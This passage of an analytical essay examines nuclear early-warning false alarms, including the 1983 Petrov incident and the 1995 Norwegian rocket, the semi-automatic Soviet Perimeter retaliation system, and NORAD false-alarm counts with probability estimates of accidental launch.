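Podvig's later account gives the satellites an even smaller role in the final decision. He writes that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, partly because they had no radars close enough to the United States to give their leaders time to think. They chose to retaliate after impact instead. Even in the 1980s, when they were preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, they expected to wait for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The 2001 chapter, however, lists launch on warning among the main Soviet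 options. Podvig concedes that it was technically possible, but considers it too risky to have been the plan. Under either account, five dots from one satellite would not have been enough to trigger a launch.

But how much of this machinery existed in September 1983? The published sources allow a partial answer:

| Element | State in September 1983 |
|---|---|
| Oko satellites | In service for nine months, with seven working |
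| Older warning radars | Full network in service since 1979 |
| New, larger radars at Pechora and Gabala | Unfinished; in service in 1984 and 1985 |
| Second satellite view from over the Atlantic | Not in place until May 1984 |
| Krokus terminals, which showed warnings to senior officers | In use at the General Staff, according to Petrov |
| Cheget, the leader's "nuclear suitcase" | Still in development, according to the Washington Post |
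| Lock requiring a "missile attack" signal | Date of introduction unknown |

The radars that could have exposed the false alarm were working. It is less certain that the lock was in place in 1983. The 2001 chapter describes it as a feature of the Soviet system but gives no date, and the chapter relies on a handful of open publications because, according to one of its notes, there is almost no information about Russian command and control. In 2000, Forden and colleagues considered it unclear who could have authorised a launch in 1983.

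Lata maintains that Oko was still being tested and that the military had not yet connected it to the control system. That would make the alarm almost harmless, but the claim is hard to reconcile with Oko's formal acceptance in 1982 and with the evidence that the alarm went automatically to the General Staff.

Some evidence supports the picture of a cautious system. Blair, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, judged that Soviet safety features had often exceeded American standards. A former official told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. But meeting that target would not have helped if the leaders had given a valid order for a mistaken reason.

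### Whether Petrov prevented a war

If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, the General Staff would have had an automatic alarm, an officer's confirmation and, for perhaps ten more minutes, no radar evidence either way. After that, the radars would have shown no missiles. Podvig thinks that somebody would still have recognised the mistake, and that the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command.

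He has good evidence that the higher command posts could reject an alarm. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran his computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, while showing a party official around. The system reported a missile attack from China, and the warning reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 an American missile that the Soviets were tracking for calibration also set off a false warning. No one started the launch procedure in either case.

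In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one centre obeyed, because officers at the others realised that the order was a mistake. They were used to unreliable equipment, and their distrust of it served as an unplanned safeguard.

The case for Petrov's importance rests mainly on timing. Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a surprise American attack and had ordered their spies to look for signs of one. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they mistook for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. Several levels of command had failed to correct the error. Chatham House argues that in this atmosphere the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation.

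"Very easily" seems too strong, given the working radars and the Soviet preference for waiting. But the preliminary command would itself have been dangerous. It would have connected links that are normally left disconnected to prevent a launch, and authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Petrov's report probably helped keep the Soviet Union from taking that step, but he was not the only safeguard between the satellite alarm and a launch. He told the BBC "That was my job" and apparently never claimed to have saved the world.

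Petrov, Votintsev and Lata had different interests in the story, and Lata plainly wanted to play it down, yet all three accepted that Oko had reported launches that never took place. That is enough to establish that a warning system can mistake an ordinary natural event for a nuclear attack without any component failing. The available memoirs and interviews do not show how often this happened, or what the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have done with a confirmed warning. Nobody has produced a record of what the General Staff discussed that night.

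### The Norwegian rocket

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, detected it and apparently set off an alarm, and the warning may have reached the Russian president.

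The rocket was larger than any previously launched from Andøya, and Forden and colleagues show why it could look like an American submarine-launched Trident missile on radar. Its first two stages fell away before rising high enough for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but then coasted into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same speed and height as a Trident's second stage. The rocket also shed its nosecone at a similar point in its flight to a Trident.

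Even a single rocket heading away from Russia could look like a threat, because it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that path could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack.

This time the satellites were reassuring, because Oko was at full strength in 1995 and detected no launches from the American missile fields. But it could not detect Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or the Pacific, so the Russians could not rule out a submarine attack. They reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

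The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget for the first time. Many accounts accept his claim. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, a duty general passed the alert to the highest levels, and for a few minutes the Russians believed an American missile was heading for them. The Watch, a defence journal, calls it the only time anyone has activated the Cheget. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack.

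Podvig now doubts most of this. In 2000 he and his co-authors accepted that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm, but by 2025 he had concluded that Yeltsin probably did not use the Cheget during the incident. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to him the following day. Early press reports were also unreliable. The Russian news agency Interfax announced that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although the region had none, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

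Yeltsin had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the story made him look firmly in charge of a nuclear power. The Russian military had an interest in presenting the episode as routine. Podvig's version fits the evidence better, although it leaves open whether Yeltsin learned of the alarm while the rocket was in the air. No account reports that anyone issued the preliminary command, without which a launch order could not have gone out. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces, also rejected the idea that the Cheget is a launch button, explaining that it sends the president's permission but military crews still have to carry out the launch.

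The radar had measured the rocket's speed and height correctly, but its operators could not tell from radar alone that the rocket carried scientific instruments. Norway had sent the information they needed. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, with the launch site's location, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The letter apparently never reached the radar crew, and Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

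## What testimony and documents show about the Perimeter system

Soviet planners developed Perimeter because they meant to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, and those explosions might kill them first. The system consists of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and the command posts and sensors that control them. It can broadcast a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has wrecked ordinary communications.

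Perimeter is better known as Dead Hand, a nickname that causes much of the confusion about the system. One former Soviet official used the nickname for the whole system, and another used it for an automatic trigger inside the system. Podvig uses it for a fully automatic machine that he thinks the Soviet Union never built. Almost everyone agrees that the rockets exist, but they disagree about whether a person has to act before the rockets launch.

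### Why the Soviet Union wanted command rockets

In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely boasted that his rockets would fire automatically. Crews in the 1960s needed five or six hours to fuel their missiles and attach the warheads, according to General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff and directed the writing of its main work on strategy. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis by Hines (1995), drew on interviews with Danilevich and about twenty other former Soviet officers, officials and analysts. The contractor BDM used the same interviews in a study for the Pentagon.

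By the 1970s the newer missiles could be ready to launch in a minute or two, and many stood in silos built to withstand a nearby explosion. Communications were now the weak point. INOBIS, a Moscow institute that carried out some of the interviews for the thesis, interviewed Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' science and technology committee. He said that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Soviet Far East. He calculated that of every 100 silos that survived an all-out American attack, only two could launch their missiles. Two Soviet research institutes had put the number at six and ten.

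Danilevich said planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. By Kalashnikov's figure, they could not count on anything close to that, however many silos they hardened.

A rocket can send its message even if cables have been cut. From near space, its transmitter can directly reach missile fields thousands of kilometres apart, and an attacker has little chance of destroying it in the short time it needs to transmit. Perimeter was also one of several backups. According to a Russian news report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, the same programme included a command aircraft for the country's three top leaders, built without passenger windows so that nuclear flashes would not blind them. It could trail an eight-kilometre antenna to transmit launch orders.

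### The parts, and the test of November 1984

Blair (1993) first explained to Western readers how the system worked, in a newspaper article titled *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He based the article on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed some of the details to him.

In Blair's account, the General Staff first sends part of the miss
unlock codes to a radio bunker, which in wartime would probably be the one at Chekhov, about 40 miles south of Moscow. The bunker's equipment can then work without further instructions from Moscow. Some devices check whether the link to the General Staff is still open, and others detect nearby nuclear explosions. If the link breaks and the detectors register explosions, the equipment assembles a launch order and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.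 The rockets record the order, take off and transmit it to the missile fields below.

Soviet engineers had good reason to protect the command rockets better than the weapons they controlled. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines that the command rockets' silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre (more than 230 times normal air pressure), compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

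On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the whole Perimeter launch chain. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow, which passed the launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart but at first saw nothing unusual in them.

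The test is good evidence that a command rocket could launch a distant missile. It cannot show whether a person would have needed to start the process in a war, because the General Staff started it in the exercise.

The chain is also highly automated at the receiving end. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter in the book Podvig edited, the rockets would broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch without their crews doing anything. Relay stations could probably pass the signal on to submarines and bombers. Podvig thinks people often confuse this automation with an automatic decision to retaliate. Bypassing the silo crews removes people who might refuse or be dead, but somebody might still have to give the order at the start of the chain.

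### Four conditions for a launch

The fullest published descriptions of Perimeter's logic come from the 2001 chapter and from Valery Yarynich, the former missile officer, who had helped build the system. Put together, they give four conditions:

- **A, authorisation in advance.** The supreme commander has given a command centre permission to retaliate without him. He would probably do so when issuing the preliminary command, which connects the launch links.
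- **E, explosions.** Sensors have registered nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Different witnesses mention light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
- **C, contact lost.** The equipment can no longer reach the leadership. Podvig's later account adds that the General Staff's central command post must have fallen silent too.
- **D, an order from the duty crew.** The people in the surviving command post decide to launch the command rockets.

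The semi-automatic version requires all four:

launch = A and E and C and D

A fully automatic version would drop the last one:

launch = A and E and C

In either version, a false alarm from satellites or radars cannot directly fire the rockets, because early warning data are not among the conditions. This is an improvement on launch on warning, where a glint of sunlight like the one Petrov dealt with could be part of the evidence for launching.

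### What would have to go wrong

A wrongful launch would require all the conditions to be met when there was no attack, or none that justified retaliation. Authorisation is the easiest condition to meet, because leaders might give it in response to a false alarm. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command is not prohibitively high. A false alarm like that of September 1983 could therefore remove one safeguard even if every part of Perimeter worked correctly.

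The explosion sensors are harder to trigger by mistake. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no nuclear flash, and lightning produces light without radiation. Requiring several kinds of signal at once guards against such false alarms, as dual phenomenology does in early warning. But when Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin did not mention this protection. He said that the system was normally off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. That answer is reassuring about earthquakes in peacetime, but one could also happen during a crisis, while the system was on.

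A more serious possibility is a real nuclear explosion that is not part of an American attack, such as the accidental detonation of a Soviet warhead or a single weapon fired by another country. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion, but the system could misclassify it as an American attack. Danilevich told Hines that the seismic readings had to show a massive strike. That requirement would rule out many such cases if the designers had set the threshold high enough, but nobody has published the threshold.

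Loss of contact has many innocent causes, including broken equipment. It could also result from a conventional attack on command posts, or from the same explosion that the sensors had detected. That last case matters because it undermines the protection that several conditions are supposed to give. The chance of both conditions being met is:

P(E and C) = P(E) × P(C given E)

An explosion in Moscow could easily destroy the links to the leadership, so the probability of losing contact after an explosion there would be close to 1. Requiring both conditions would then offer little more protection than requiring an explosion alone. If the two were unrelated, the probability of losing contact would be small, and the combination would be very unlikely.

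The last check is the crew, who could wait, try another communication line or decide that one explosion did not mean war. A machine could do these things only if its designers had thought of them beforehand. But the crew would be underground with much the same readings as the machine, cut off from anyone who could explain them, and expecting an attack because their leaders had switched the system on. They would probably catch an obvious fault, though it is much less clear that they would recognise a single accidental explosion as an accident.

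An early design was more dangerous. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, starting a timer. The command rockets would have launched unless somebody sent an order to stop before the timer ran out. This was meant to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died, while allowing them to cancel after a false alarm. The planners rejected the design, partly because the order to stop might not work.

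With the timer, a broken telephone line would have been enough to cause a launch once the leaders had activated the system, whereas with explosion sensors it is not enough. The table compares the three designs after activation.

| Event | Timer | Sensors without a crew | Sensors with a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, and leaders cancel in time | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| False alarm, but the cancellation does not arrive | Launch | No launch | No launch |
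| False sensor reading while leaders remain in contact | No launch if they cancel | No launch | No launch |
| One accidental nuclear explosion that also cuts contact | Launch | Launch, unless the threshold is higher | Crew decides |
| Real attack that kills the leaders | Launch | Launch | Crew decides |

The last two rows show both the appeal of a crew and the objection to it. A crew can refuse to retaliate after an accident, but it can also refuse after a real attack, which a planner who wants certain retaliation will count as a defect.

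### What the witnesses say about automation

Yarynich became the main public witness to the human role in Perimeter. He spoke at length to Thompson (2009), whose Wired article made the system widely known. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarises his description: officials switch the system on, it looks for explosions and tries to contact the leaders, and if it cannot reach them, retaliation is treated as due. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in its own summary that the power to launch passed to someone in a hidden bunker, so the system was not totally automatic. David Hoffman, the journalist who interviewed Petrov, also drew on Yarynich and gave a similar account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). He reported that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it.

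Several of the officials Hines interviewed described a more automatic system. One was Vitalii Kataev, who had advised on missiles in the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

| Source | Basis | What launches the command rockets after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, in Hines | Responsible for missile control systems | Sensors; nobody needs to push a button |
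| Kataev, in Hines | Central Committee adviser on missiles | Either an order from the centre or sensors alone |
| Danilevich, in Hines | General Staff strategist | A person; planners rejected the automatic idea |
| Blair | Interviews with designers and operators | Mostly equipment, with a small team for mechanical steps |
| Yarynich, in Thompson | Helped build the system | Someone on duty in a bunker |
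| Hoffman's book | Interviews, including with Yarynich | A crew in a bunker |
| The 2001 chapter | Blair, Yarynich and a few other publications | A human order from a command centre |
| Podvig, 2025 | Soviet documents and Yarynich's later book | Someone in the chain of command |

Korobushin and Kataev gave the strongest testimony that Perimeter was fully automated. Both held jobs in which they should have known how it worked. Kataev described two specific ways to launch the command rockets. In the first, the central control system gave the order. In the second, which he called Dead Hand, a leader released a block at the centre, and each rocket could then be launched by its own automatic trigger connected to sensors. He said the rockets were definitely operational by the early 1980s, and that the designers expected everyone who could make the decision to be dead by the time the rockets flew.

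But the two men are not fully independent witnesses. Hines interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office in December 1992, and Kataev joined the conversation. Each may have been confirming what he already knew, but one could also have picked up details from the other.

Danilevich's testimony is harder to interpret. He first told Hines that after a massive hit a missile would take off and signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons, "the same as you had". When Hines objected that in the American system somebody had to push a button, he agreed, "Yes, that's right." Later in the interview he said automatic retaliation had never been put into practice because it was very dangerous and could cause an accidental nuclear war. The most natural reading is that his first answer referred to automatic transmission of the launch order and his last to an automatic decision to launch. A former General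 Staff colleague considered Danilevich better informed than Korobushin about strategy, but Korobushin, who specialized in control of the missile forces, may have been the better source on whether a particular trigger existed.

Blair's version falls in between. In his account, a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic. If those procedures come after activation, the system is semi-automatic, since it cannot launch unless a person acts. However, an officer who turns a key as soon as three lights come on is a weaker safeguard than one whose orders allow him to doubt the lights. In 2025 Podvig still considered it unknown how much freedom the crew would have.

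The best evidence is a 1985 internal paper in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee department responsible for the defence industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Podvig published an extract in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov wanted leaders to be able to activate the system in a crisis, and added that they should notify the adversary.

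Belyakov would hardly have complained about the neglect of a system that was already in service. Perimeter's entry into service is usually dated to January 1985, two months after the full test. The paper is hard to reconcile with Kataev's testimony, especially since Belyakov apparently ran the department where Kataev had worked. Secrecy is unlikely to have kept Belyakov from knowing that the system was in service, because his department oversaw the missile industry.

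The document does not describe Perimeter itself, and our knowledge of the crew's role depends heavily on one man, Yarynich. Thompson and Hoffman both relied on him, the 2001 chapter drew on his work and Blair's, and Podvig's later list of conditions cites his 2003 book. The agreement among these four publications is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

Still, the system was probably semi-automatic. The documentary evidence and Danilevich's last answer agree with Yarynich's account, and the 2001 chapter gives a plausible reason for leaving out the automatic mode. The chapter says only that the automatic version was never deployed "by all indications", and adds that designers may have reserved the guaranteed-launch feature for a command centre inside Yamantau Mountain in the Urals, which was apparently still unfinished in 1997.

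### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets first. The Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio transmitter on Minuteman missiles, so that Strategic Air Command could still reach its forces after a nuclear attack destroyed other links. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union built the same type of system after the Americans did. A person had to decide to launch the American rockets, and the system had no sensors that could trigger a launch instead. The Air Force retired it in 1991.

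Korobushin remembered another American influence, flying command centres that he said used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He said that the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. His description of the American aircraft is doubtful, but it suggests that Soviet officers thought the United States had automated more than it had.

The United States planned for the death of its president by giving other people launch authority in advance. Blair writes that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair called them America's version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people holding launch authority.

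The comparison is fair for the conditions, since both systems required advance authorisation, explosions and lost contact. In the American version, senior commanders had to judge whether the explosions and loss of contact had really occurred, using whatever other information reached them. That arrangement makes a mistaken response to a single accident less likely, but it also gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war. Perimeter kept the authority in Moscow until a crisis, then concentrated it in one or a few command posts.

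### Whether Perimeter made leaders more patient

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made an accidental nuclear war less likely, and said its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". He told Thompson that if a Soviet radar picked up an alarming but unclear signal, the leaders could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, they could switch it off again.

Danilevich independently mentioned false warnings from flocks of geese as a reason Soviet planners distrusted launching on early warning data.

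The argument works against only one of the two pressures on a leader. Perimeter reduces the fear that nobody will be left to order retaliation, but it cannot protect the missiles in their silos. A leader who thinks an attack will destroy most of them still has a reason to fire first or fire on warning. Viktor Yesin, who was chief of staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, said in 2018 that by the time Perimeter was working, Russia could launch only the few weapons that had survived. He said that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes.

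Perimeter also cannot have been the original reason the Soviets preferred to retaliate after impact, because Podvig dates that preference to the late 1960s, well before the system existed. Its command rockets did make that strategy more workable. In 2020 Russia published a nuclear doctrine that lists reliable data on a missile launch against it among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig cautions that declaring such an option does not make it the preferred one, but at the least, having Perimeter did not persuade Russian leaders to give up that option.

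No published record shows a leader waiting out an alarm because Perimeter was on, or even switching it on in a real crisis. Yarynich's claim is therefore best read as an account of what the designers intended. The intention is sensible, but acting on it requires leaders to hand over the authority to retaliate when they know least about what is happening.

The other common objection is that a secret system cannot deter anybody. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirised this problem with a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody had told the Americans about. Perimeter was also secret, and even Soviet arms negotiators did not know about it, according to io9's *Russia's Doomsday Machine*, which summarises Thompson's article. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described the system to him.

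A secret Perimeter could not deter American planners, because they could not fear a system they had never heard of. Secrecy matters much less if its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, because only they needed to know about it. Belyakov wanted an automatic system that would frighten the other side, so he wanted the other side to know when it was on. Danilevich added that the Soviet Union tried to convey in other ways that retaliation was inevitable, by publicly threatening a full nuclear response to even one American weapon. He admitted that this was propaganda and that the leaders would in fact have met to discuss what to do.

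### What Russia has confirmed

The clearest official statement came in December 2011, when Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way of sending orders when other means could not reach some launchers. His account confirms the command rockets and fits Podvig's description of a backup communication channel, but it does not confirm that the decision to launch is automatic.

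In November 2018 Yesin said Perimeter was functioning and had "even" been improved. His former post makes him a credible source, but he had retired and was not speaking for the government. As Russian Defense Policy pointed out, he did not describe how anyone would activate the system, or mention the sensors and communication checks that might let it operate automatically. The improvement could have been, for example, a new radio or rocket.

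On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with President Trump. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's post was a taunt and gave no information about the system's condition or whether it was switched on.

Other claims are less well supported. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter evaluated the situation and made decisions independently, and that Russia had taken it off combat duty in June 1995 at American insistence. He gave no source for either claim, and the second conflicts with Karakaev's statement unless Russia later put the system back on duty.

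Russia could have retired the old command rockets in 1995 and kept the system running with new ones, which may explain the date. According to a note to the 2001 chapter, the original rockets were modified versions of the SS-17 and SS-20, and a newer version of Perimeter uses modified SS-25s, which travel on mobile launchers. Podvig reported in 2025 that the command system had never operated in the automatic mode Belyakov wanted, but his evidence comes from Soviet documents, so it doesn't cover any changes Russian engineers have made since.

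## How often the systems err, and what that implies for automatic launch

The crew in Perimeter's bunker and the duty officers at the American command posts both have to decide whether to believe their equipment. The number of alarms they have to reject gives some idea of how much depends on them. The US government released enough figures in the early 1980s to estimate that number for the American system, but there seems to be no public count for the Soviet or Russian one.

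### The official counts

Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Duty officers held these when a sensor detected something that was clearly not a threat, or when somebody had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. They held another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 because a detection might have threatened North America. In those 18 months, four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. The causes were an old rocket body, a simulated attack, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president.

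Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, published a longer series from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
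| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The routine conferences were not false alarms, since nobody reported an attack. The 999 conferences on possible threats were closer to false alarms. They took place about every two and a half days on average, and were six times as frequent in 1983 as in 1977. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for holding a conference, so the equipment may not have become less reliable.

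Even the last column is uncertain. Odom's note of 21 June 1978 describes that day's threat assessment conference as the third of the year, but NORAD's series has only two for all of 1978. The zeros after 1980 are also hard to interpret, because NORAD had changed its practice. According to Marsh, by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault in his own computers before calling a threat assessment conference if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. That is an improvement, but it means that an alarm that counted in 1979 might not have counted in 1983. Marsh and Bowsher were probably counting different things when Marsh wrote in March 1985 that there had been no false alarms since 1980 and Bowsher told Congress six months later that the false events had not stopped.

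Barrett, Baum and Hostetler reported in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) that NORAD had released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. No current figures seem to be public.

### What a machine would have done at each level

Consider a machine that launches as soon as a warning reaches a given level. With the 1977–1983 counts, the average time before it fired would have been:

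| Level that triggers the launch | Average time to a launch |
|---|---|
| Routine display conference | 3.4 hours |
| Display conference on a possible threat | 2.6 days |
| Threat assessment conference | 14 months |
| Missile attack conference | No launch in seven years |

Nobody has proposed a machine that would fire at the lowest levels. The top level looks safe only because officers had already rejected every alarm below it. A machine that waited for a missile attack conference would still depend on people to decide that the attack was probably real.

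The third level has a similar problem. A machine that treated the threat assessment conference of 3 June 1980 as evidence of an attack would have launched after every command post had concluded that there was no attack.

A more sensible design would disregard the conferences and launch only if satellites and radars both reported an attack. If it took its data directly from the sensors, neither the simulated attack of November 1979 nor the faulty chip of June 1980 would have triggered it. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 would have been harder to rule out, because a second sensor would have confirmed the missiles and only the projected landing area was wrong. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that launches from that site were not unusual, but a machine could take this into account only if someone had supplied that information.

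### Why an alarm alone is weak evidence

False alarms matter so much because real attacks are so rare. The following example is an illustration, and its attack probability is an assumption. Say the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and every attack would set off an alarm. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months make about 2.7 serious false alarms a year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the share of alarms that are real:

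P(attack given alarm) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 2.7) ≈ 0.0004

With no other evidence, the chance that an alarm was caused by a real attack would therefore be about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,700. Although the sensors in this example never miss an attack, almost every alarm is false because errors are thousands of times more common than attacks.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If the chance of attack were 1 in 100 a year, an alarm would be real about 0.4% of the time. That figure could be much higher in a crisis. If the chance of attack during one very tense month were 1 in 10, and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, an alarm would be real about 31% of the time. Officers would be right to take it far more seriously than in a quiet month, but it would still probably be false.

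Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general evidence that an attack was likely, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence might already be positive, so a single false alarm from the satellites or the radars could be enough. Blair adds that NORAD worried about sabotage and would treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

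Intelligence can reasonably inform estimates of how likely an attack is. But unlike radar, it cannot show whether a particular satellite has just made a mistake. In the example above, a "high-confidence" alarm would still be more likely false than true after taking intelligence into account.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, is a strong answer to this problem if the sensors fail independently. In a second illustration, a satellite system and a radar system each raise two false alarms a year, at random times. A false alarm from one coincides with a false alarm from the other if it comes within ten minutes before or after, a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of coincidences a year is:

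2 × 2 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00015

That is about once every 6,600 years. With the same assumed attack rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the attack would be real about 87% of the time when both systems raise an alarm together, compared with far less than 1% of the time when only one does.

Marsh made a similar calculation for the real system. She assumed one false alarm a year, averaging NORAD's six threat assessment conferences in 1978–1980 over six years, and calculated how often two would overlap for long enough to launch a counterattack. This would happen at most once in 19,467 years for land-based missiles and once in 58,400 years for submarine-launched missiles. If the president were willing to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor, which is what Marsh means by "launch on warning", the wait for an accidental launch could be as short as a year. She concluded that the United States would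 probably never launch by accident if it kept to the two-sensor rule.

Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the assumption of independence. Returning to the illustration, imagine that one false alarm in every thousand comes from a fault that affects both systems at once. With two alarms a year, shared faults would cause:

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 joint errors a year

A fault that causes false alarms in both systems once in 500 years, on average, would do so about 13 times as often as chance coincidences. An alarm from both systems would then be real only about 32% of the time. Such a fault would be very hard to find in advance because it would occur so rarely.

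A single fault could plausibly affect both satellite and radar warnings. It could come from the computers that combine the two streams of data, or from test data, because a realistic exercise has to simulate the same missiles in both streams. A nuclear explosion could also confuse or damage both the satellites and the radars.

Adding more sensors does not necessarily make warnings more reliable. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarises a 1987 assessment by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary. Carter thought that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give the same false report on the same day unless they shared a way of failing. But he noted that sensors normally disagree somewhat because they are not calibrated closely enough to match. More sensors produce more conflicting reports and require more complicated processing,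 which can make officers more likely both to miss a real attack and to believe in a false one.

How often the machine errs also depends on how it combines the reports. If it launches when any two of five sensor systems agree, any of ten pairs could trigger a launch. If each system erred twice a year, chance alone would produce a false agreement about once in 660 years. A machine that required all five to agree would hardly ever launch by mistake, but it might also fail to launch in a real attack.

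### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable, however careful the staff, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. When a system is also tightly coupled, each event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to stop. Adding a safety device may make things worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

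Scott Sagan tested this theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. Hayes lists many of his cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear climbing a fence set off a security alarm at one base. The wrong alarm sounded at another, and crews there prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the warning radar at Thule. If one of the weapons had gone off, commanders could have lost contact with the radar at the same moment as a nuclear explosion, which is what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that nuclear weapons may have made deliberate war less likely, but the complex, tightly coupled arsenal built around them had made accidental war more likely.

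The opposing view comes from researchers who studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few accidents. They credit backup equipment, constant training, leaders who put safety first and a culture in which people report mistakes. Those who apply this high-reliability view to nuclear command argue that the American system has all of these, and that it is loosely coupled enough for people to recover from an error. They think crises may even be safer than ordinary times, because everyone is paying attention.

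Near misses do little to settle the argument, because Sagan emphasizes how close they came to disaster and his critics emphasize that someone stopped them. It is more informative to ask whether supposedly independent checks fail together.

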